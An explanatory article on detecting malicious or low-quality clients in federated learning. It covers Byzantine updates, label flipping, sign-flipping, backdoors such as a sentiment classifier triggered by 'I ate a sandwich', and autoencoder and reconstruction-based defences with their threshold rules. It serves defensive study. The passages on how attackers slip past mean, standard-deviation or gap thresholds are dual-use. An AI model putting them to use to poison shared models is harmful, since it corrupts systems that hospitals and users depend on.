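# Filtering malicious or low-quality clients in federated learning using reconstruction error and update divergence

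## What does the server see, and how can one bad client harm the shared model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Its uses include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard and credit rating for small firms at WeBank (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025).

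Federated learning protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the data used to train the model. A hospital with a faulty camera, a company with wrong labels or a deliberate attacker can damage the model without anyone noticing. Researchers have looked for warning signs in what the clients send, including reconstruction error and divergence. Reconstruction error measures how badly a network rebuilds something belonging to the client, while divergence measures how far the client's change to the model is from a reference. A server can use either measure to reject a client's contribution or give it less weight.

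### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds a model w_t, which is in practice a long list of numbers, the parameters. It picks some of the clients at random and sends them w_t. Client k, which holds n_k training examples, adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, that is, in many small steps that each aim to reduce the model's error on its own data. It ends with a model w_k and sends that back. The change that its training made is the client's update:

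Δ_k = w_k − w_t

The server then combines the models. The standard rule, FedAvg (short for federated averaging), weights each client by the amount of data it holds:

w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k = w_t + Σ_k (n_k / n) · Δ_k

n is the total number of examples among the clients in the round. The two forms are equal because the shares n_k / n add up to 1, so the result is the same whether clients send whole models or only updates. A client with 600 of the round's 1,000 examples gets a share of 0.6.

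For each client, the server receives a list of parameters and a count, n_k. One of the small image networks that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters, and nobody can tell from any single one what the training images looked like. The server also cannot check n_k against data it never sees, so a client that overstates it gains a larger share of the average. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among several practical problems outside the scope of their paper.

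### Why an average is fragile

Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data and the model has a single parameter. Nine clients send an update of +1 and the tenth sends −20. The mean update is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the parameter decreases even though nine of the ten clients sent an increase.

This is not a quirk of the numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad client can force any weighted sum to any value it likes, as long as its own weight is not zero. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way at all.) Let the server compute Σ_i λ_i V_i from the vectors V_i that m clients send, and let U be the result that client m wants. It sends

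V_m = U / λ_m − Σ_{i<m} (λ_i / λ_m) · V_i

and everything the others sent cancels out. In the example each λ is 1/10, so a client that wants the mean to be −5 sends −50 − 9 = −59. The exact calculation requires knowledge of the other updates, which Blanchard and colleagues grant to the attacker. An attacker without that knowledge cannot hit a chosen target precisely, but it can still push the mean a long way with a large enough vector. The obvious remedy is to set λ_m to zero, and as Blanchard and colleagues remark, this requires a means of detecting which client is the bad one.

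*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the damage in the simple case of linear regression. The expected error in the model's parameters equals f_a, the share of the total weight that malicious clients hold, multiplied by a term that depends on the distortion they add and on the training inputs. The server controls f_a but not the distortion, and every method of scoring clients is in effect a way to reduce f_a without knowing in advance which clients are malicious.

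### Kinds of bad client

A low-quality client can harm the shared model without attacking it. It follows the protocol but trains on poor data, such as images from an old endoscope or pictures in which blood obscures the view. *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro et al., 2025) describes a clinic whose camera is permanently blurred. Its local model learns to rebuild blurred images well, and once the server includes that model in the average, the shared model no longer treats blur as a defect. The paper calls such a client an "expert forger", although the client does not intend to deceive. The server receives an update produced by real training. The update may be unusually long or point in an unusual direction because the model had more to change, but the same can be true of an update from a sound client with rare data.

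An idle client does no training and returns w_t unchanged, so Δ_k = 0. If one of ten clients does this while the others send +1, the mean falls from 1 to 0.9, which slows learning. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled processes among the failures they consider, and in their model the server treats a worker that sends nothing as if it had sent a zero vector. The server can easily spot an exact zero, but a little random noise is enough to hide it. A rule that penalises only distance from w_t will rate the idle client as the best in the round.

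Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker changes the labels in the training data but leaves the training procedure alone. In one variant that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker replaces label l with L − l − 1, where L is the number of classes, so that among the ten digits 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Subtler versions confuse only a pair of similar classes. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) simulates attackers who relabel cats as dogs and ankle boots as sneakers. The server again receives the result of genuine gradient descent. It never sees the false labels, only their effect on the direction in which the update moves the model.

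In model poisoning, the attacker alters its update directly. It may send random noise or flip the update's sign. For example, in a model with two parameters, an honest update of (3, 4) has length 5. The flipped update, (−3, −4), also has length 5, so a server that only limits length accepts it, as Li and colleagues point out. The server can detect the flip by checking the update's direction. If the attacker instead multiplies the honest update by ten, it sends (30, 40), which has the same direction but can be detected by its length of 50.

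A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. Li and colleagues backdoored a sentiment classifier so that it rated any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. The model works normally on other inputs, so a server that tests it on ordinary examples will find nothing wrong. The attacker often has to scale up the update so that it survives the averaging, and this scaling may be the only visible sign of the attack.

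### Honest clients differ too

Bad clients would be easier to detect if honest clients sent similar updates. Honest updates are similar when the clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), as if one large dataset had been shuffled and divided among them. Real clients' data are usually non-IID. For example, one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, or one phone owner writes in British English and another in American. The best model for one client may therefore be a poor one for the population.

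Researchers study this in controlled experiments by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by label, cut them into 200 shards of 300, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients. Most clients therefore held only two different digits. A network that needed about 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data needed more than 200 on this split.

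Later work mostly uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to 1. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws the class shares q of each client as

q ~ Dir(α · p)

where p is the overall mix of classes and α is a positive number, the concentration parameter. As α grows without limit, every client gets the same mix. As α approaches 0, each client holds a single class. A common variant draws, for each class, the shares that go to the different clients, which makes the clients unequal in size as well. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) uses this variant; at α = 0.05 its clients held only two or three classes, and at α = 5 they were far more balanced.

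Many experiments set α to 0.5, but papers disagree on how hard a test that is. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls it severe heterogeneity, while *FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026) calls it uneven but not extreme. Papers also define α differently. *Rethinking LoRA* assigns α to every class, whereas the 2019 paper divides α among the classes. With ten equal classes, α = 0.5 therefore means 0.5 per class in *Rethinking LoRA* and 0.05 per class in the 2019 paper. Each class's share of a client's data then has a standard deviation across clients of about 12 percentage points under the first definition and about 24 under the second. A claim that a defence works at α = 0.5 is hard to interpret without the formula used.

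A Dirichlet split also varies only the labels, so it does not simulate differences in cameras or lighting. The blurred-camera experiments of 2025 instead distributed labels evenly across 20 clients and gave 30% of those clients corrupted images. Success in one setting is weak evidence of success in the other.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network made up of an encoder, which compresses the input into fewer numbers, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the input from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and its reconstruction, so the network learns to encode in those few numbers the patterns that its training data share.

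If the second number in every input pair is double the first, as in (1, 2) and (3, 6), one number is enough to store the pair. An encoder can turn (x, y) into z = (x + 2y) / 5, and the decoder then returns (z, 2z). The pair (2, 4) gives z = 2 and comes back as (2, 4), with no error. The pair (3, 1), which breaks the pattern, gives z = 1 and comes back as (1, 2), with a squared error of (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 5.

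But the autoencoder also reconstructs (−2, −4) perfectly, even if every training pair was positive, because the reverse of a familiar input still fits the pattern. Real autoencoders are non-linear and much larger (the kidney-stone system of 2025 compresses patches of 256 × 256 pixels into 128 numbers), so they may not share this weakness. Even so, a low error means only that the input fits a pattern the network has learned, not that it is harmless.

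### Three quantities under one name

The literature on federated learning uses "reconstruction error" for three different things, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

In the kidney-stone work of 2025 the shared model is itself an autoencoder, and what it rebuilds is the client's own data. Each client runs its images x_i through w_t before training and reports the average error:

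E_k = (1 / n_k) · Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i; w_t), x_i)

Here f(x_i; w_t) is the rebuilt image and ℓ is the mean squared difference between it and the original image x_i. A high E_k means that the client's images do not look like those the shared model has learned to rebuild. Only the client can compute E_k, so the server has to trust the value the client reports. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues combine E_k with divergence into a single trust weight. Their 2026 paper keeps the symbol E_k but uses it for a classifier's error on labelled images rather than reconstruction error.

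Other methods place the autoencoder on the server and rebuild the update. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019) proposed this, and Li and colleagues tested it against several attacks. In its plainest form the error is

e_k = ‖Δ_k − AE(Δ_k)‖²

where AE(Δ_k) is the rebuilt update and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The client reports nothing extra, but the server must be able to read each client's update separately. Some methods rebuild activations instead, meaning the outputs of the neurons inside the client's model when the server feeds it test inputs. Hallaji and colleagues use random noise as the input, and *FL-CLEANER* (2025) uses a prepared set of trigger inputs. In all these cases a high error means that the update, or the behaviour it produces, differs from the material on which the server trained its autoencoder.

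Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *FedREDefense*, do without an autoencoder. Their server tries to reproduce the update by simulated training. It starts from w_t, trains on a handful of artificial examples (ten, for instance), and adjusts those examples until the resulting model ŵ has changed in as nearly the same way as the client's. The error is what remains unexplained, as a fraction of the update's squared length:

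e_k = ‖(ŵ − w_t) − Δ_k‖² / ‖Δ_k‖²

If the simulation reproduces none of the update and ŵ stays at w_t, the error is exactly 1. Xie and colleagues typically observed values between 0 and 0.3 for honest clients and between 0.7 and 1.0 for altered updates. A high value suggests that the update did not come from training on any data. A client with a blurred camera or flipped labels did train, so it should in principle pass this check, but a high E_k on the client's own images could reveal the blur. For an idle client, the error is undefined because the fraction is 0/0.

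### Excluding a client or lowering its weight

Once the server has scored every client, it can filter or weight their updates. Filtering removes a suspicious client's update from the average. In the ten-client example, excluding the client that sent −20 restores the mean to +1. Weighting keeps every client but gives suspicious ones less weight. If the bad client gets a tenth of the weight of each of the others, the average is (9 − 2) / 9.1, or about 0.77, which has the right sign but is still below +1. If the attacker sends −200 at the same reduced weight, the average falls to about −1.2, so a weighting rule is safe only if a client's weight falls at least as fast as its update grows.

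Filtering needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can itself do harm. Li and colleagues exclude every client whose error exceeds the round's average, and *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) applies the same rule to client models. Unless all errors are equal, at least one is above the average, so in a round without attackers this rule excludes at least one honest client. Xie and colleagues use a fixed threshold, which can keep every client, but they permanently exclude a client after a single failure.

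Weighting makes such mistakes less harmful. An honest hospital with rare cases keeps some influence on the model even when its score is poor, and it can recover if later scores improve. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) compromises by keeping a flagged client's weight low for several rounds without excluding it. The better policy depends on the clients. A client that can send anything can do harm even with a small remaining weight. Among hospitals with imperfect cameras, the server is more likely to lose useful data by excluding an honest client.

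## How can an autoencoder on the server recognise a malicious update?

Using an autoencoder against bad clients requires examples of ordinary updates, which the server must collect or generate. It also requires choosing which part of each update to feed into the autoencoder and how large a reconstruction error to tolerate. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes autoencoders as powerful defences against deceptive updates, but how well they have worked depends heavily on these choices.

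### Scoring clients by their weights

In the 2019 proposal, *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, the server trains the autoencoder on client models that it saved in earlier rounds. A whole model is too long to use as input, so the server takes 3,000 weights at random from the last convolutional layer, which in the small image network of the experiments has about 9,200. The autoencoder squeezes these numbers through layers of 64 and 32 units and rebuilds them. The squared error Err_k then gives each client an anomaly score:

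A_k = (1 + Err_k) / (1 + min_j Err_j)

The client with the lowest error scores exactly 1. The server replaces the usual share n_k / n with

α_k = n_k · A_k^(−L) / Σ_j n_j · A_j^(−L)

where L sets how strongly the score counts. L = 0 gives FedAvg, and the experiments used L = 2.

The 1s in the anomaly score make the protection depend on the scale of the errors as well as their ratio. If the best client has an error of 0.10 and an attacker 0.60, the attacker's score is 1.60 / 1.10 = 1.45, and it keeps 47% of the weight of an equally large client with the lowest error. If both errors are a hundred times larger, 10 and 60, it keeps only 3%. Very large updates are less of a problem because, as long as the autoencoder cannot rebuild them, their error grows with the square of their length. With L = 2, their weight therefore falls with the fourth power of the length, much faster than the update grows.

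The experiments used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each writer is a client. Twenty clients took part in each round, and 30% of them behaved abnormally by flipping the signs of their weights, adding Gaussian noise, or training in the direction that increases the model's error. When the server excluded every client with an above-average score, the model was almost as accurate as FedAvg without attackers. Under sign-flipping, it was at least 10% more accurate than a model built from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

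An autoencoder trained on client models saved from earlier rounds also learns to reconstruct attackers' weights if attackers took part in those rounds. It receives weights from only one layer, so it cannot detect an attack that changes only the other layers.

### Training the detector on public data

In 2020, Li and colleagues removed the dependence on earlier clients by producing the autoencoder's training examples on the server. The server trains a model of the same design as the clients' on a public dataset and saves the weights after each step. No client's unusual data have influenced these weights, so they are examples of ordinary learning. The server then randomly samples each set of weights to produce a small vector. Li and colleagues chose random sampling because it is fast, and left the search for a better summary to later work.

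The short vectors train a variational autoencoder. An ordinary encoder turns its input into fixed numbers. A variational encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, draws a random value from that distribution and passes it to the decoder. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty,

D = ½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. The penalty holds the codes together in one region, so that neighbouring codes decode to similar outputs. In this detector the code has 100 numbers, and the encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 500 units.

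In every round, the server shortens each client's update in the same way, passes it through the autoencoder and computes the reconstruction error. It excludes every client whose error is above the round's mean and applies FedAvg to the rest. Honest clients with non-IID data also differ from the centrally trained model, but Li and colleagues argue that they differ much less than malicious clients do. They support this with plots of the codes, in which honest and malicious clients form separate clusters.

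They tested the method with 100 clients per round. For noise and sign-flipping, 30 or 50 of these were attackers; for backdoors, 20 on MNIST and 30 on the other datasets. They reported detection as an F1 score,

F1 = 2c / (2c + h + m)

where c is the number of attackers caught, h the number of honest clients excluded and m the number of attackers missed. A perfect detector scores 1. On FEMNIST the scores were 1.00 for noise, 0.97 for sign-flipping and 0.87 for backdoors. On MNIST they were 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00, and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.93.

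An F1 score combines missed attackers and wrongly excluded honest clients into one number. With 30 attackers, a score of 0.87 could mean that the server caught them all but excluded nine honest clients, or that it missed seven and excluded no honest clients. In the second case, seven clients would still be training the backdoor into the model.

A larger problem with these scores is that Li and colleagues generated the detector's training examples from the test data of the same three benchmarks, so their server had a clean dataset from the same source as the clients' data. Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025) object in *FedCLEAN* that a real server will most likely not have a dataset of that size. The scores show how well the detector works with nearly ideal reference data, but give little indication of how well it would work when the server's public data only roughly resemble its clients'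 data.

Li and colleagues also argue that a small distortion by an attacker does little harm, while a large one produces a high reconstruction error. This is reasonable for attackers who act separately, but it does not cover small deviations that many attackers coordinate. An honest client that adds noise to its update to protect its privacy may also look like a noise attacker.

### Where to draw the line

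Suppose five honest clients have errors of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. The mean is 0.12, so the mean rule excludes the two above it even though there is no attacker. If two attackers with errors of 0.60 join, the mean rises to about 0.26, and the rule excludes only the attackers.

The attackers themselves create the margin that protects the honest clients. If the honest clients' average error is h, the attackers' is a, and attackers make up a share f of the round, the overall mean is

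h + f · (a − h)

The rule keeps an honest client if its error exceeds h by at most f · (a − h). In the example, this margin is 2/7 × 0.48, or about 0.14, and no honest client is more than 0.02 above h. Without attackers, f and the margin are both zero, so the rule excludes roughly half of the clients. High detection scores in experiments with 30% or 50% attackers are therefore no evidence that the rule is safe in an ordinary round.

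The 2019 paper also suggested the median as a threshold. In the first round, it excludes the same two honest clients. In the round with two attackers, the median is 0.13, so the server excludes both attackers and the honest client at 0.14. Unless there are ties, this rule removes half of the clients or just under half.

A more lenient threshold is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, mean + λ · SD. Hallaji and colleagues use it in FedNIA with λ = 2. For the five honest clients, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the threshold is about 0.15, so all five stay. If one attacker with an error of 0.60 joins them, the threshold rises to 0.56 and the server catches the attacker. With two such attackers, the mean is 0.26, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the threshold is about 0.69, so both pass. Statisticians call this effect masking, where extreme values inflate the standard deviation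 and so raise the threshold meant to exclude them.

Hallaji and colleagues justify their threshold with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Pr(E − μ ≥ λσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + λ²)

The inequality does not prove that a client above the threshold is malicious. Because the server computes μ and σ from the same errors that it is judging, the inequality also caps the share of clients that the rule can exclude in any round, at 50% for λ = 1, 20% for λ = 2 and 10% for λ = 3. With λ = 2, the server can therefore exclude at most one client in a round of seven, since 20% of seven is 1.4.

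FedNIA's tests used up to 10 attackers among 50 clients (20%). Because the rule excludes only errors strictly above the threshold, it can remove at most nine clients in such a round, and it would remove none of the attackers if all ten had the same error. Good accuracy at that share of attackers must therefore come partly from averaging, which dilutes the poisoned models that remain.

### From weights to activations

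FedCVAE, a method that Gu and Yang published in 2021, shows why later researchers stopped feeding weights to the autoencoder. Its server subtracts the geometric median from every client's shortened weight vector and passes the result through an untrained autoencoder. The reconstruction error is small for vectors near zero and large for long ones, so it is in effect a distance from the median. This fails when an attacker sends the same small number for every weight, probably because the weights of a trained network are mostly small anyway. When Ben Ghali and colleagues set every weight to 0.01, about half of the attackers got past FedCVAE.

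However, a network with identical weights behaves strangely. If all its parameters are zero, it gives the same output for every image. *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines the activations of each client's model. The server keeps a secret trigger set of 100 images from the MNIST test data. Before federated training begins, it trains a model on these images, saves a copy after each epoch (one pass through the data) and records how the second-to-last layer of each copy responds to them. It then subtracts the geometric median of these responses and trains a conditional variational autoencoder on what remains. "Conditional" means that the encoder and decoder also receive the image's label, so the autoencoder learns what a normal response to a 3 or an 8 looks like.

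In each round of FedCAM, the server runs every client's model on the same images, subtracts the geometric median of the clients' responses and computes the autoencoder's average reconstruction error for each client. It excludes clients whose error is above the mean. Bellafqira and colleagues tested this with 1,000 clients, 50 of them in each round, and 10% or 30% attackers. FedCAM and FedCVAE did about equally well against noise and sign-flipping, but only FedCAM kept its accuracy when attackers set all parameters to zero. FedCAM also stopped a backdoor in which a white square of 10 × 10 pixels made the model classify an 8 as a 3, whereas FedCVAE was unstable against it. All clients had IID data, which is the easiest case for any method that looks for outliers.

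FedCLEAN extends FedCAM to non-IID data and shares two of its authors. Ben Ghali and colleagues first repeated the test of FedCAM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with 100 clients, half of them in each round, and 30% attackers. They divided the data either by a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1 or by giving each client only two classes and unequal amounts of data.

With no attackers, FedCAM excluded between 47% and 49% of the honest clients, as expected from the mean rule. Yet the model's accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points below that of undefended training. Li and colleagues had also claimed, without giving figures, that their mean rule does almost no harm when every client is honest. Both results are plausible on benchmarks where many clients hold similar data and can stand in for one another. They give little reassurance to a hospital that is the only one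 with a certain kind of patient, because excluding it would hardly change accuracy on a common test set.

FedCAM failed against sign-flipping. It admitted 51% to 53% of the attackers and excluded 47% to 50% of the honest clients, which is no better than chance, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. If these rates cover the whole run, they may exaggerate the detector's weakness, because once a few attackers have ruined the model, the honest updates are no longer normal either.

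Ben Ghali and colleagues changed both the training of the autoencoder and the threshold. Their server uses 250 trigger images and discards the responses from the first ten epochs, when a new model's activations are noisy and unlike those that come later. They also had to prevent the autoencoder from ignoring its input. The activations produce very small reconstruction errors, so training can gain more by driving the penalty D to zero, at which point the code carries no information about the client. They therefore minimise

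error + β · D

with β = 0 at first, and raise β only after the network has learned to rebuild its input.

To replace the mean threshold, the server sorts the clients by error and accepts the one with the lowest. It then goes up the list and accepts each client whose error is less than δ above that of the client before it. At the first larger gap it stops and excludes everyone who is left. The permitted gap is a fraction of the round's range of errors:

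δ = 0.3 · (largest error − smallest error)

For the five honest clients, δ is 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012. Neighbouring errors differ by 0.01, so the server keeps all five. With two attackers at 0.60, δ is 0.15 and the gap between 0.14 and 0.60 is 0.46, so the server excludes both. Unlike the mean or the mean plus two standard deviations, the gap rule gives the right answer in both rounds. But an extreme value can make the gap rule fail too, as the last row of the table shows.

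| Errors added to the five honest ones | Above the mean | Above the median | Above mean + 2 SD | Beyond the first large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Excludes 2 honest | Excludes 2 honest | Excludes none | Excludes none |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | Excludes both attackers | Excludes both attackers and 1 honest | Excludes none | Excludes both attackers |
| 0.60 and 5.00 | Misses 0.60 | Excludes both attackers and 1 honest | Misses 0.60 | Misses 0.60 |

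An attacker that controls two clients could sacrifice one, by giving it an enormous reconstruction error, to protect the other. FedCLEAN should limit this attack because it maps the activations into the range from 0 to 1 before reconstructing them, which makes such an error unlikely. The gap rule can also exclude honest clients when there is no attack. If the honest clients' errors were 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.20, δ would be 0.03 and the server would exclude the last client, even if its data were harmless.

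In the experiments, FedCLEAN excluded every attacker that used noise, identical weights, sign-flipping or updates multiplied by ten. It excluded no honest clients during attacks and fewer than 1% when there were no attacks. FLEDGE, a defence that combines clustering with a measure of direction, excluded few honest clients in rounds without attackers but admitted 51% to 86% of the attackers that multiplied their updates by ten. Scaling an update changes how the model responds to images but not the update's direction.

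These are the best figures on non-IID data for any autoencoder method whose false exclusions were explicitly counted. Because the training and the threshold changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The tests included no backdoors or flipped labels. On MNIST with two classes per client, FedCLEAN and FedCAM both filtered perfectly under the noise attack, yet FedCLEAN's model reached only 85% accuracy and FedCAM's 92%. Ben Ghali and colleagues attribute the gap to the random assignment of images to clients. If they are right, chance alone can change accuracy by seven points in these experiments, so smaller differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better.

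In *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the server runs one image from its test set through each client's model and turns the activations into a heat map of the regions that most support the predicted class. An autoencoder reconstructs the heat maps, and a large reconstruction error marks a client as suspicious. The attackers keep their models close to the shared model in distance, so a distance check alone would miss them. Zheng and colleagues report perfect detection on SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (100 object classes).

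They flag a client only if its heat maps look suspicious over several rounds, so that an honest client isn't flagged for one bad round. The delay may also give an attacker time, and Ben Ghali and colleagues warn that a single successful round is often enough to ruin a model beyond recovery. Waiting is safer against attacks that need many rounds to take effect.

### Doing without real images

FedCAM, FedCLEAN and the heat-map method all need test images on the server. FedREDefense avoids this by simulating a client's training on artificial examples. In FedGuard, each client trains an autoencoder on its own data and sends the decoder to the server, which uses the decoders to generate test images and tests every model on them. In Ben Ghali and colleagues' comparison, FedGuard excluded between 56% and 96% of the honest clients when the data were non-IID and there were no attackers. A client with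 few images of only two digits can hardly train a good decoder, and Ben Ghali and colleagues add that the decoders may leak information about private data.

In each round of FedNIA, the server generates 100 inputs of random noise, feeds them to the current shared model and to every client's model, and averages each model's activations. It trains the autoencoder on the shared model's activations and measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs each client model's activations. The autoencoder has a separate part for each layer, and training gives every layer equal importance because a layer with hundreds of neurons would otherwise outweigh an output layer with ten.

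Hallaji and colleagues give a mathematical reason for looking at activations. Let φ(w) be the average activations of a model with parameters w, and let J be the matrix that records how fast each activation changes with each parameter. For a small update,

‖φ(w_k) − φ(w_t)‖² ≈ Δ_kᵀ · JᵀJ · Δ_k

This formula measures an update by its effect on the model's behaviour. Take a model with two parameters, a and b, and one activation equal to 10a + b. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but the first changes the activation by 10 and the second by 1. However, the formula measures only the model's response to noise. Noise will almost never contain the patch of pixels that triggers a backdoor, so the server can detect the backdoor only if training the backdoor has also changed how the model responds to inputs without the patch.

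Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), split among 50 clients by a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5. Between 2% and 20% of the clients corrupted their images, flipped labels or planted a backdoor. FedNIA had the best average rank in every category of attack, but its lead was not statistically significant over RFA, which uses a median of the updates, for backdoors, or over FLAME, which clusters and clips them, for flipped labels. With 100 honest clients, FedNIA learned more slowly than FedAvg at first, while its autoencoder was still poor, and later reached about the same accuracy.

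Hallaji and colleagues also varied λ. At λ = 1 the server missed fewer attackers but excluded many more honest clients, and at λ = 3 the reverse was true, so they chose 2 as a compromise. The best value depends on how many attackers there are, which the server does not know. Cantelli's cap makes λ = 2 a poor choice if attackers might exceed a fifth of the clients.

### Repairing an update

A server can also use the autoencoder's output in place of the client's update. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this with updates that have already passed two filters, one against clients that send nearly identical updates and one against outliers. This step is meant to counter attackers who add a little harmful noise to a good update, leaving it too similar to honest ones for the server to exclude safely.

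The server first combines each client's update with its earlier ones, giving older updates less weight, and scales the result to length 1. It then passes the weights between the last two layers through an autoencoder trained on vectors the server accepted in the past. A clustering algorithm divides the clients into a group with small reconstruction errors and a group with large ones. The server keeps the vectors in the first group unchanged and replaces each vector in the second with its reconstruction. Ideally, the reconstruction keeps what the update has in common with normal ones and removes the noise.

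Wan and colleagues measured the benefit of the repair step by switching it off. On CIFAR-10, with 15 attackers among 50 clients, their table shows accuracy falling by between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on the attack, although their text gives a maximum of 3.01. The complete defence reached 73% to 74% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for FedAvg without attackers. The repair's contribution is therefore small, and it is rather uncertain because each figure is the mean of only three runs. The filters matter more against some attacks. Removing the outlier filter, for example, lowered accuracy under label flipping by more than ten points.

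A server that repairs updates does not have to decide whether to exclude a client, but it can erase an honest client's contribution less visibly than exclusion would. The clustering algorithm forms two groups even when every client is honest, so the server may rewrite sound updates in any round. The simple autoencoder that had learned to double a number turned the pair (3, 1) into (1, 2). If (3, 1) were the update from a hospital with rare cases, the server would still count the hospital as a participant, but it would use (1, 2) in the average and lose what the hospital had learned from those cases.

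## Can the server test whether an update came from real training?

An autoencoder flags updates that look unusual, so it can flag an honest client with unusual data. FedREDefense, by Xie and colleagues, instead tries to reproduce the update through simulated training to test how the client made it.

### Rebuilding an update by training

The server keeps ten artificial examples for each client k, each an image with a label. The images start as random noise and the labels as zeros. The server then adjusts this set, K_k, to minimise

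‖ŵ_N − w_t − Δ_k‖²

where ŵ_N is the model that results from starting at w_t and training on K_k for N steps. Xie and colleagues used N = 5.

The search has two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training on the artificial examples, with a learning rate η_k that sets the size of each step:

ŵ_{n+1} = ŵ_n − η_k · ∇f(K_k, ŵ_n)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the training loss. After five steps, the outer loop compares the simulated change, ŵ_5 − w_t, with the client's real update. It calculates how a small change in each pixel, each label and η_k would affect the gap, then adjusts them all to shrink it. Then the inner loop starts again from w_t. At the end, the server divides the remaining squared gap by the squared length of the update to get the reconstruction error e_k. It excludes the client if e_k is above 0.6.

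In a model with two parameters, a client might send (3, 4), which has a squared length of 25. If the best simulated update is (3, 2), the gap is (0, 2) and e_k = 4/25 = 0.16, so the client passes. Another client might send (−3, −4). If the best simulated update is (0, −1), the gap is (−3, −3) and e_k = 18/25 = 0.72, so the server excludes the client. The threshold is lenient, since a client can pass even if the simulation leaves more than half of the update's squared length unexplained.

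An arbitrary vector probably fails even this lenient test because the server has too few numbers to adjust. Ten colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with their labels, give it about 31,000, while the network that Xie and colleagues trained on such images has more than a million parameters. The server therefore cannot reproduce most of the directions in which the model could move. If the updates it can reproduce formed a flat subspace, that subspace would capture at most about 3% of the squared length of a random vector, leaving an error of about 0.97. This is only a rough estimate, because real attacks are not random vectors and the set of reproducible updates is not flat.

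Xie and colleagues rely on an observed gap between the errors of honest clients and attackers, and do not prove that invented updates are irreproducible. The average error of honest clients was 0.18 on CIFAR-10, 0.31 on CINIC (a larger dataset that adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10) and 0.36 on Fashion-MNIST. Three attacks that push the model away from the honest average had errors of 0.97 or more, and two backdoor attacks had errors of 0.78 to 0.83. A threshold of 0.6 separates the honest averages from all five attacks. However, the average honest error on Fashion-MNIST was twice that on CIFAR-10, so a server training a different kind of model would have to measure honest errors again before relying on this threshold.

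The search takes a lot of computation because every outer step involves a complete run of simulated training. Xie and colleagues reduce the computation by keeping each client's artificial examples from one round to the next, since the client's real data hardly change, and by stopping as soon as the error falls below 0.6. On CIFAR-10 this took an average of 2.4 outer steps per client per round, compared with about 61 for a version that always ran a fixed number. However, they had tuned every version until it detected all the attacks perfectly, and a real server could not be tuned this way unless the malicious clients were already known. A client that never passes uses the full allowance of 1,500 steps on CIFAR-10 or 5,000 on Fashion-MNIST, but too small an allowance would exclude honest clients whose updates take longer to reproduce. Early stopping also shows only that a client passed, not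 how low its error could have gone, so the score is of little use for setting a trust weight.

### Independence from the other clients

The error e_k depends only on the shared model and client k's own update, so adding fifty attackers to a round would not change any honest client's score. The test therefore doesn't need an honest majority. Under the mean rule of the autoencoder methods, by contrast, one client's result could change because another client joined the round. The test also doesn't need clients to have similar data. A children's hospital passes if the server can reproduce the hospital's update, even if no other client sends a similar one.

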